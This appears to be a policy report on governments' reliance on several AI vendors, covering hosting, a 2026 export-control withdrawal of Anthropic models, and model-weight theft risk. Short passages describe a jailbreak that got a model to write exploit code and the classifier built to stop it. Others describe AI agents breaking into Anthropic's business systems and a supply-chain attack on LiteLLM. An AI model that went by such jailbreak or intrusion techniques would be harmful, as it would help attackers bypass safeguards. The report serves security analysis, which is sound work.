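The Pentagon has not published a price for putting each model on a different host, but it has already paid some of the cost through JWCC, its contract with four cloud companies. Oracle's *3 imperatives for building the digital shield* advertises a cloud for every level from IL2 to top secret.

Hardware seems to be a bigger obstacle. Google's cloud had secret and top secret approvals by May 2025. But the following year, Google was still negotiating to add racks of graphics processors so that Gemini could run in classified settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*. The talks also covered Google's own chips, TPUs, which would give the classified networks at least one model that didn't need NVIDIA's processors.

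Separate hosts also need spare chips. If three hosts each carry a third of the work and one fails, the other two must each carry half. Each host, and so the whole system, therefore needs 50% more capacity than it normally uses. With two hosts the extra is 100%, and with four it is 33%. That much spare capacity is hard to provide when Stanley is already short of capacity for ordinary use. But no extra is needed if the military can put off less urgent work. With three equal hosts, the remaining two can still do two-thirds of the normal load, which is more than enough if only a fifth of that load is urgent.

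Staff may be harder to find than chips. OpenAI runs its own safety software and sends engineers with security clearances to help the government. For every additional host, it would have to maintain that software and probably find more of those engineers. Government staff would also have to approve each system and secure the connections between clouds, the "seams" that worried the contracting officer in 2018.

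Separate hosting can also make leaks more likely, as adding vendors does. If each host had an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, copying the same documents to three hosts would raise the annual chance of a leak from 2% to almost 6%. It is therefore probably worth separating only the work that the military can't go a few days without, and copying only the documents needed for it.

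### The platform the Pentagon doesn't own

In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) argue that changing suppliers does not address a deeper dependence, because the military mostly rents its AI from a few technology companies and so has limited ability to control or oversee it. They are especially concerned about data. Maven holds information from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, along with the tools that turn it into targeting recommendations. Taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military.

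The government has changed suppliers on Maven twice and still does not own the system its analysts use. Google was the main company on the original project until it withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over its contract. In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude from Maven and brought in ChatGPT and Grok, while Palantir kept the platform.

They are less convincing about the models. In October they wrote that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but they cited reports from March. Michael's account is hardly neutral, but it is more recent, and by September he was saying that all the Maven work had moved.

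The department favors competition because it expects no single company to stay ahead or always accept its terms. Michael called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and said he wanted "diversity of supply." Kahn, the Georgetown researcher, told DefenseScoop that staff who can compare several models' answers learn sooner that the models differ and where each goes wrong, which should make them less likely to trust any of them blindly. Competition also gives the department bargaining power. Warren objects to using it to pressure Anthropic, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push the company to give up its restrictions.

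Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI systems, starting with the data. They would still let it buy commercial products, and they accept that their plan would bring inefficiency and upfront costs. Those costs could be large. The Defense Intelligence Agency has spent eight years developing MARS to replace a Cold War-era system. Palantir has filed a protest arguing that the agency is wasting money on unreliable results when it could buy a commercial product, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Eight years is a long time, even if Palantir's opinion of the results deserves some suspicion because it wants to sell the agency that product.

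Competition among developers has made the Pentagon less dependent on any one model, and it lets officials credibly threaten to switch when they negotiate with OpenAI or SpaceX. It gives them much less leverage over Palantir, because none of those models can replace Maven. Officials could reduce their dependence on Palantir without building their own platform by requiring the company to supply regular copies of Maven's data, including the labels and links analysts have added, in a form that another company's software can read. They would then need to pay a second company to load a copy and show that it works.

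## The 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's strongest models, June 2026

On Friday, June 12, six weeks after the Pentagon announced its eight agreements, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its models without a license. The restriction came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., and it applied even to foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organizations that defend computer systems, through a program called Project Glasswing.

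Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The order did not affect its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

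In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using all Anthropic products, while other customers kept using them. The June letter cut off every customer's access to two products but left the rest available. A second developer is a useful backup in either situation, though after an order like the one in June, an older model from the same developer may work nearly as well.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
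|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Small number of Glasswing partners | Unreleased |
| June 12 | Suspended | Suspended | Unreleased |
| June 26 | Suspended | More than 100 US companies and agencies | About 20 approved organizations |
| July 1 | Public | Approved US organizations | About 20 approved organizations |
| July 9 | Public | Approved US organizations | Public |

### How using a model became an export

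Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately notify one company that a particular export now needs a license, even if the department's published rules did not previously require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

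It was also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. When somebody in Ottawa typed a question into Fable 5, they received an answer but not the model's weights. Under American rules, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California may have exported it to that person's home country, but Fable's users never received the technology itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power.

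Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to the technology itself, because a rival can send the model a massive number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exclude a program's machine-readable code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter's restrictions applied equally to Canadians.

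Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. But an order can be effective without a strong legal basis. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," according to the Miami Herald, and Anthropic complied while disputing the order. Even the provisional ruling against the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic had taken four weeks, longer than the entire 18-day withdrawal. An agency that loses a model on a Friday evening needs a substitute long before a court can rule.

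### The jailbreak and the terms of return

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Claude for many government customers, had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

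Some alarm was reasonable, because Fable 5 shared a model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the best model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials may not have known on June 12 how much the technique could unlock. But later evidence made the danger look small. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

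Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. The company argued that new releases would essentially stop if Commerce held the whole industry to that standard.

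The two sides settled without resolving that argument. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the restored product was slightly less useful to customers. Commerce's letter of June 30 listed three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity.

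Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. It set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane suggests that customers use their contracts to make vendors show that they can substitute another model. This is a sensible precaution for government buyers too, provided the same order doesn't cover the substitute.

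### Who lost what

The order was meant to keep foreigners from using the models, but American intelligence staff also lost access. Parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access because their permission to use the model came through Project Glasswing. A person familiar with the matter said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements.

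Other agencies had less to lose. Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026) reports that officials had been discussing whether to give the main civilian cyberdefense agency full access to Mythos, and that agency technology chiefs were struggling to get the model or work out how to use it. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly supported the order. Most of the Pentagon was already replacing Claude because Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, though the NSA, part of the same department, was evidently still using it.

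There seems to be no public account of what these agencies used in the meantime. They may have gone back to an older Claude model, moved to another developer or put the work off. An older Claude model would usually have been the easiest choice, because staff already knew how to prompt it and the agency might already have approved it. OpenAI also offered a version of GPT-5.5 for cyber defenders, which the order did not mention. Either model would probably have been good enough for office work, but a red team that relied on Mythos 5 may have noticed a large difference.

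The models had also been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have built an important system around them. The June withdrawal was therefore a mild test of what happens when a model becomes unavailable.

American agencies could have reduced even this loss. NSA employees have to be US citizens, so a separate service open only to them would have done much of what the order required. Anthropic would still have had to keep its own foreign employees away from the models behind that service. Commerce dealt with both problems on June 26, when it exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restrictions. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

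Foreign governments had to wait longer. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the order cut off Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, without warning. It also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to systems it was evaluating. It is unclear how much other government work in those countries depended on the two models.

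When the models were withdrawn, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been offered access to Mythos but was not yet using it. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the agency was still negotiating the terms of use in early June. ENISA gained access only in September, for defensive work, and without the newer Mythos 5.1. The American order was only part of the reason for the delay. According to Techzine, the two sides had spent months arguing over the nature and scope of the access.

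### When the same government restricts a second developer

An agency with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI was well protected on June 12, because the letter named only Anthropic. Within two weeks, however, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI released the model to organizations the government had approved, about 20 of them according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

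OpenAI agreed but objected to the practice becoming permanent. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the practice "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Government specialists tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to the public on July 9. A White House official told Axios that the administration had not given OpenAI permission because none was necessary. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, says governments can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

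From June 26 to June 30, the newest general-purpose models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were unavailable to most customers. This was less serious than losing both vendors, because OpenAI's customers still had GPT-5.5 while they waited for the new model. Only Anthropic's customers had lost something they were already using, and no government lost all its American AI in June.

The events of June showed that one government can restrict two competing developers within two weeks, using an order for one and a request for the other. The legal theory in the Anthropic letter would apply to any American model that foreigners use over the internet. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Commerce whether it had sent similar letters to other developers or intended to. Chatham House's *The US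 government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes another rule that could affect several vendors at once, a June 5 directive that federal agencies end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products.

The US government has partial control over this kind of common-cause failure. It can weigh the loss to the NSA before it issues an order, and it can exempt its own agencies afterward. Allies can only ask Washington for access. Downing Street spent days lobbying for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The EU also had to take its case to the White House, although Anthropic was willing to supply the model, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

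Suppose a European government uses three American developers. Each has an illustrative 10% chance a year of becoming unavailable for its own reasons, and there is a 5% chance that the US government cuts off all three. The chance of losing every model is then about 5.1%, and adding a fourth American developer would barely change it. Replacing one of the three with a domestic developer that the US government can't cut off lowers the chance to about 0.6%, or 1.2% if the domestic developer is twice as likely to fail as each American one. A government in this position gains much more from adding a supplier in a different jurisdiction than from adding another American one, as long as the domestic model can do the work.

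The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that hosting American services on French soil might help France negotiate with Washington but would not stop those services from being switched off.

### France buys at home

France had chosen a domestic supplier well before the June order. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry gave Mistral AI, the leading French developer, a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition. The agreement lets the armed forces and related public bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, use Mistral's models, software and services, The Star reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Mistral said it would run them on France's own infrastructure and fine-tune them on defense data, according to Marchandon.

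This gives the French military a supplier that a letter like the one of June 12 could not apply to. The developer is French, and the military needs no foreign company's permission to keep using a model that already runs on its own servers. It can also tune the model on data that it might hesitate to send to an American firm.

France's independence does not extend to hardware. *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that France controls its military's AI supercomputer, ASGARD, but that Hewlett-Packard designed it and it runs on NVIDIA chips. If Washington refused to license the next batch of chips, France would keep the AI it had but fall further behind each year.

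It is harder to say how much capability France gives up, because there is no good public comparison of Mistral's models and the American ones on French military work. For some of that work, it may give up very little. The ministry's AI platform, GenIAI, has more than 100,000 users and offers translation, document summaries and administrative help. A model well short of the frontier can do those jobs, but finding flaws in critical software takes a stronger one. The Council, which strongly favors European AI, described the loss of models such as Mythos as a serious vulnerability and warned that France has very few places where developers can work at the frontier.

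France has reduced its exposure to Washington, but if it bought only from Mistral, it would again depend on a single vendor, which a foreign company might one day take over.

### Britain signs with several developers

Britain has made agreements with more companies but committed itself to less. In 2025 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* provides for sharing information about models' capabilities and risks and may expand OpenAI's work with the AI Security Institute. It is voluntary and not legally binding, leaves future procurement decisions open, and does not guarantee British ministries access to any particular model at any given time.

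Three of the four developers are also American or American-owned (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google). The exception is Cohere, which is Canadian. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* criticizes the OpenAI agreement as one of a growing number that embed large American companies in British public services. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions defense and national security among the areas where AI could help. Cohere would be the natural candidate for a supplier outside Washington's direct reach, but a memorandum falls far short of deploying a model on British government systems.

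The memoranda are more useful when the problem lies with one company. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the AI Security Institute Mythos 5.1 to test before its release, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In June the problem came from Washington, so a relationship with a second American developer offered no such assurance.

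Britain keeps access to the strongest models most of the time and avoids paying for a weaker one. Some British defense companies would like more independence. In June, BAE Systems, Babcock and others announced plans to help design what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, RUSI reported. Building a true frontier model would take a great deal of money and computing power, and much of the hardware would probably be American.

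### Whether independence is worth the price

Most governments lost little in June, which is the first argument against buying a weaker domestic model. If a ministry replaces its American model with a domestic one that gets 5% less useful work done, it loses as much over a year as it would from 18 days without any AI. If the domestic model gets 20% less done, the loss is equivalent to 73 days. An 18-day ban that leaves older models running is a small loss by comparison, unless such bans become very frequent.

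But this calculation treats every day as equally important. The US is probably most likely to cut off an ally during a serious quarrel, which may also be when the ally most needs its AI. A quarrel between governments could last much longer than one with a company that had strong reasons to settle. The Council cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. The US sanctioned him in 2025, and in June 2026 he still had no access to American digital services. Yet even the Council thinks a large or lasting cutoff of ordinary office software and cloud hosting is unlikely.

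A government can get much of the protection for less by using American models every day and keeping another model ready for work it can't interrupt. The backup could be a domestic model or an open-weight model from almost anywhere, since no one can recall an open-weight copy already on the government's servers. Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to RUSI. Many governments would hesitate to use a Chinese model for secret work, and the best open models still trail the best closed ones by some months. But Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was among the models that reproduced the results in Amazon's jailbreak report, so the gap may already be small for some security work.

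## Whether each added developer is another theft target

A backup supplier protects a government against an order like the one in June 2026, but it is also another company holding valuable model weights and perhaps government documents. In October, Senator Jim Banks said that the Pentagon was rapidly expanding its partnerships with AI companies and that adversaries were working just as quickly to steal American technology and "exploit any weak link" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

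Someone who prefers a single vendor could argue that a spy agency needs to steal only one model to study and practice on. The agency would go after the company with the worst defenses, so a government that buys from four developers would be about as secure as the worst of them. They could add that each contract puts weights in more places, that spies could learn from it which models the military depends on, and that the officials who check vendors' security have to divide their time among more companies. Ending a contract after a theft also wouldn't get the weights back.

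Most of the theft risk at each added developer probably existed before the government bought from it, so it is probably a mistake to attribute all of that risk to the government, as this argument does. The rest of the argument is true or at least plausible.

### What a contract adds

Foreign spies would presumably still want Anthropic's model weights after the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Mythos 5 is so good at finding software flaws that it is worth stealing whoever its customers are, and the same goes for the best models from OpenAI and Google. A government contract probably adds only a little to the already strong motive to steal from these companies.

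A government contract may raise the risk of theft much more for a small developer than for a large one. A spy agency might ignore a company with modest models until it starts handling military documents, and the company may have had no reason to prepare for spies before then.

A contract can also create new things to steal, and what they are depends on where the model runs. The table is based on a judgment about how such services usually work, and a particular contract may differ.

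| Where the model runs | New copy of the weights? | Who holds prompts and logs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Usually not | The developer |
| The government section of a commercial cloud | Usually, in the host's data center | Mostly the host |
| Government servers with no internet connection | Yes | The government |
| Government servers, with an open-weight model | Yes, but anyone can download the original | The government |

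When an agency uses the developer's own service, it sends its prompts to computers that already hold the weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an AI company, evidently OpenAI, as saying that it offers outsiders its most capable models this way so that the weights "remain controlled." The drawback is that the agency's prompts leave its own systems.

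Classified work needs separate installations. Putting three developers' models on the Pentagon's unclassified network and its three classified ones would take 12 installations, each with at least one more copy of a developer's weights.

Twelve more copies may still add less risk than they appear to. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' laptops. A thief would probably rather attack a laptop than a guarded server with no outside connection. An extra copy adds more risk when the new host is easier to break into than the developer.

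Two early leaks came from people who had received the weights from the developer. In 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. In both cases the developer's own defenses could not protect the weights once someone else had a copy. Neither case is a close parallel to a theft from a classified network, because neither model was the best of its time and Meta had shared LLaMA fairly widely.

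This objection mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models. The original weights of Reflection's Beam are public, so adding Reflection as a vendor doesn't increase the risk of their theft. The drawback is that any attacker can already practice on the model.

A thief could still take a version of Beam that the government had tuned on its own examples. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, so an agency that tunes a model on secret reports should treat the new weights as secret too. The same applies to closed models, and an agency that tunes four models on such reports has four sets of weights to protect.

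The government's prompts and logs may be the most important added target, because they don't exist until it becomes a customer. A series of questions about one port or one missile can reveal what an agency is planning and what it doesn't know. A thief who wants that information doesn't need the weights and may find the logs on a less protected system.

### How well the developers defend themselves

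The usual measure of a developer's security comes from RAND's 2024 study on protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says RAND identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each. RAND then defined five security levels, each named for the attackers it should be able to stop.

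| Level | Attackers that the defenses should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

How much a security gap between two vendors matters depends on the attacker. If one vendor is at SL2 and the other at SL3, a criminal gang would find the first much easier to steal from. A leading state agency that made the theft a priority could probably steal from either. Adding the SL2 vendor therefore makes less difference against that agency than it seems, because the first vendor was already vulnerable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed set of requirements for AI data centers, says only that defenses at SL5, the top of the scale, "could plausibly thwart" such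 an agency's operations.

Outsiders cannot easily place the developers on this scale. The speaker in *Security* said the answer was "not publicly stated anywhere" and could only offer a personal estimate.

The developers' published safety frameworks give limited information about how well they protect their models from theft. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended protections in terms of RAND's security levels. Anthropic used its own scale, and when it tightened security that May, it said the new measures were aimed mainly at non-state attackers. xAI's framework also set the goal of stopping a motivated non-state attacker. These positions are more than a year old, and the companies may have improved their defenses since. They are also mostly statements of intent, so they are weak evidence of whether an attack would succeed.

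An outside rating has the same weakness if it relies on published documents, because the company that publishes the most will tend to score best. A company may say little because its security is poor or because it doesn't want to help attackers. Instead of guessing which, a government can refuse to sign until it has seen the results of test attacks by specialists the vendor didn't choose.

### Four incidents

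Without a good comparison, known incidents are some of the best available evidence of how outsiders and insiders gain access to a developer's secrets.

On July 13, 2025, the day before the Pentagon announced its award to xAI, a government employee accidentally published a private xAI key on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The employee worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk. According to Krebs on Security (2025), anyone with the key could interact directly with more than four dozen of xAI's models. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* put the number at 52 or more, including the newest version of Grok. The employee reportedly took the key down soon after a warning, but it still worked the next day, according to CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key*.

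The key let people send questions to the models but did not give them the weights, and xAI could cancel it. This incident comes closest to supporting the objection, because the leak came from inside the government. But Krebs on Security had reported in May that an xAI employee had leaked another key, for private models belonging to SpaceX and Tesla, so the company's keys could evidently leak without a government customer's involvement.

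The second incident involved Mercor, a supplier that several developers shared. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026. The thieves reportedly took four terabytes of data. Alger (2026) reports in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* that the stolen material allegedly included source code, internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

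The breach most clearly harmed Mercor's contractors. By late April the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over exposed personal information, including biometric data, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The breach may also have harmed AI developers by revealing how leading models are trained, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic investigated.

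The attackers reached Mercor by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code affected more than 2,500 organizations and exposed their passwords and keys, according to OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary. An agency that used LiteLLM as its gateway could have had its access keys for every vendor stolen at once.

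The third incident was a test, although the two sides disagree about whether it followed the rules. On October 26, 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former DOGE staff, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and office software and reached salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

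Anthropic said the agents never reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its weights. They did see some customers' contact and account details, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the other companies' products. If so, the incident is evidence that Anthropic's own software withstood attack better than those products did.

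Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. It would also be unfair to single out Anthropic for the weakness. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called connected outside software an enormous problem for everyone, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

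The last case is still in court. On September 30 OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign that they had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one charge of intercepting conversations, 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reported.

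The device's purpose is unclear. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), the defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that the engineer was stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors replied that the investigation wasn't over. A judge allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors have since asked to return the engineer to custody, citing extensive ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

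A microphone can pick up know-how, though not weights. RAND argues in a later report that know-how is far harder to contain than weights, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The training methods at Mercor and the messages about models at Anthropic belong in the same category. This kind of loss helps a rival build its next model, but it does less direct harm to a government customer because the rival doesn't get a copy of the model the government runs.

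None of the reports on these four incidents describes stolen weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because a spy agency that had copied a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the developer might not know. The incidents are also a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a developer that finds a hidden microphone and calls the FBI would look worse than one that never finds it.

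These cases suggest that a government contract is not the main reason developers have security trouble. Mercor's attackers reached it through software that thousands of companies used. Cathedral chose Anthropic while the Pentagon was finishing its removal of Claude. The DOGE leak did involve a government employee, but it happened before the Pentagon announced its award.

### An example with unequal vendors

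Suppose a government's only vendor has a 5% chance each year that someone steals its model weights. The government then adds three vendors with a 10% chance each, perhaps because they are younger companies with smaller security teams. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one vendor loses its weights in a given year rises from 5% to about 31%, and the chance that all four do is 0.005%, or one year in 20,000. If the government divides its work equally among the four, the expected share of that work running on a stolen model rises from 5% to 8.75%.

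The 31% includes risk that the government's purchases don't create, because thieves could steal from the three added developers even if the government didn't buy from them. Suppose each of the three would face a 9% risk of theft without a contract and a 10% risk with one. The chance of a theft from at least one of the four developers would then be about 28% without the added contracts and 31% with them. If the concern is that an adversary will get hold of some frontier model, the government's decision accounts for about two percentage points of the risk, not 26.

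The government's purchases matter more for the security of its own systems. Attackers who rehearse on a stolen model mainly threaten the agencies that use it, so the harm depends on how much government work runs on each vendor's model. The loss of secrets depends on which vendors hold them. A government can change how it divides its work and secrets among vendors without dropping any of them.

| Arrangement | At least one theft | Expected share of work affected | Secret data exposed |
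|---|---|---|---|
| First vendor only | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four vendors, equal use, all hold secrets | 31% | 8.75% | 31% |
| First vendor has 85% of use, all hold secrets | 31% | 5.75% | 31% |
| First vendor has 85% of use, only it holds secrets | 31% | 5.75% | 5% |

The last column assumes that whoever steals a vendor's weights also gets any secret documents it holds, and that the documents can't be stolen any other way. Mercor and Cathedral both suggest that break-ins don't always follow this pattern. Still, giving the weaker vendors little work and no secrets returns the two harms that fall directly on the government to about their original levels.

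Giving one vendor most of the work sacrifices some protection against a very bad year. If the government divides its work equally among vendors, the chance that thefts affect at least three-quarters of it falls from 5% to about 0.2%. If the first vendor does 85% of the work, the chance returns to 5% or slightly more. The government then has to rely on moving the work quickly after a theft, but it may not learn about the theft for months.

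The 31% also assumes that each vendor faces separate attackers. Suppose instead that one spy agency has enough skilled people for one serious attempt a year, and that the percentages are its chances of success against each vendor. With four vendors to choose from, it picks one of the weaker ones, and the chance of a theft rises from 5% to 10%. This increase is much smaller than the rise to 31%, and it fits the idea of a weakest link better.

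But attempts are taking less time and effort. Cathedral's agents needed less than 12 hours, and Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations. If an attacker can try every vendor, the figure moves back toward 31%.

Shared suppliers also make the 0.005% figure unreliable, because one attack on software that all four developers use could expose all their weights. The LiteLLM attack reached a company that worked with three developers, though as far as is publicly known, it had no consequences that severe.

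The example also treats all stolen weights as equally useful, but they become less useful once the government moves to a newer model, because an attacker who has been practicing on the old one has to find out which attacks still work. A stolen list of informants can be just as dangerous five years later. If officials have time to fix only one thing, it should probably be the security of the documents.

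### What the buyer can do

A government can refuse to give a vendor sensitive work until the vendor meets a minimum standard, such as SL3 with yearly testing of its defenses by outside specialists. In the example, terms that cut each added vendor's risk from 10% to 5% would lower the chance of at least one theft from 31% to about 19%. The expected share of work affected would return to 5%, even if the government used every vendor equally. But a strict standard may exclude small developers that can't afford to meet it, including some the government wanted because they differed from the others.

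Banks's bill, which he introduced with Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would require some of this. Large AI contractors would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their weights, confirm every 90 days that what they reported is still accurate, and report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it. The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent. A small developer on a trial contract could fall below that threshold even if its security was the least well understood. The Pentagon could put the same duties in its smaller contracts without waiting for Congress.

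Reducing the number of copies costs less. Several agencies can share one installation instead of each having their own, and a vendor can delete old versions when it installs new ones. The government should also ask whether every model has to be on every network. Having fewer copies can make the service less reliable, because a second copy in another building is useful when the first building loses power, but two well-guarded copies will usually be enough.

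An agency can also issue keys that expire after a few hours and work only from government networks. A key like the one on GitHub would then have been of little use to a stranger, even though xAI had not yet canceled it.

Keeping data apart takes more engineering. The agency stores its own documents and sends a model only the passages needed to answer a question. The vendor deletes prompts after a fixed period, and the agency keeps its own logs for investigating misuse. Developers may resist because they also monitor how customers use their models. OpenAI's agreement leaves it in charge of its own safety checks on classified work, and those checks may require access to prompts. The agency and the developer can agree on a short retention period or run the checks inside the government's installation.

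These measures make it reasonable to keep a reserve vendor that is ready to take over but does little work in the meantime. It could handle perhaps 5% of the load, all of it routine work that involves no secrets. Engineers would finish its security approval and build its connections to secret files in advance, then leave those connections closed. Staff would practice opening them a few times a year, using invented documents, to find any faults before an emergency.

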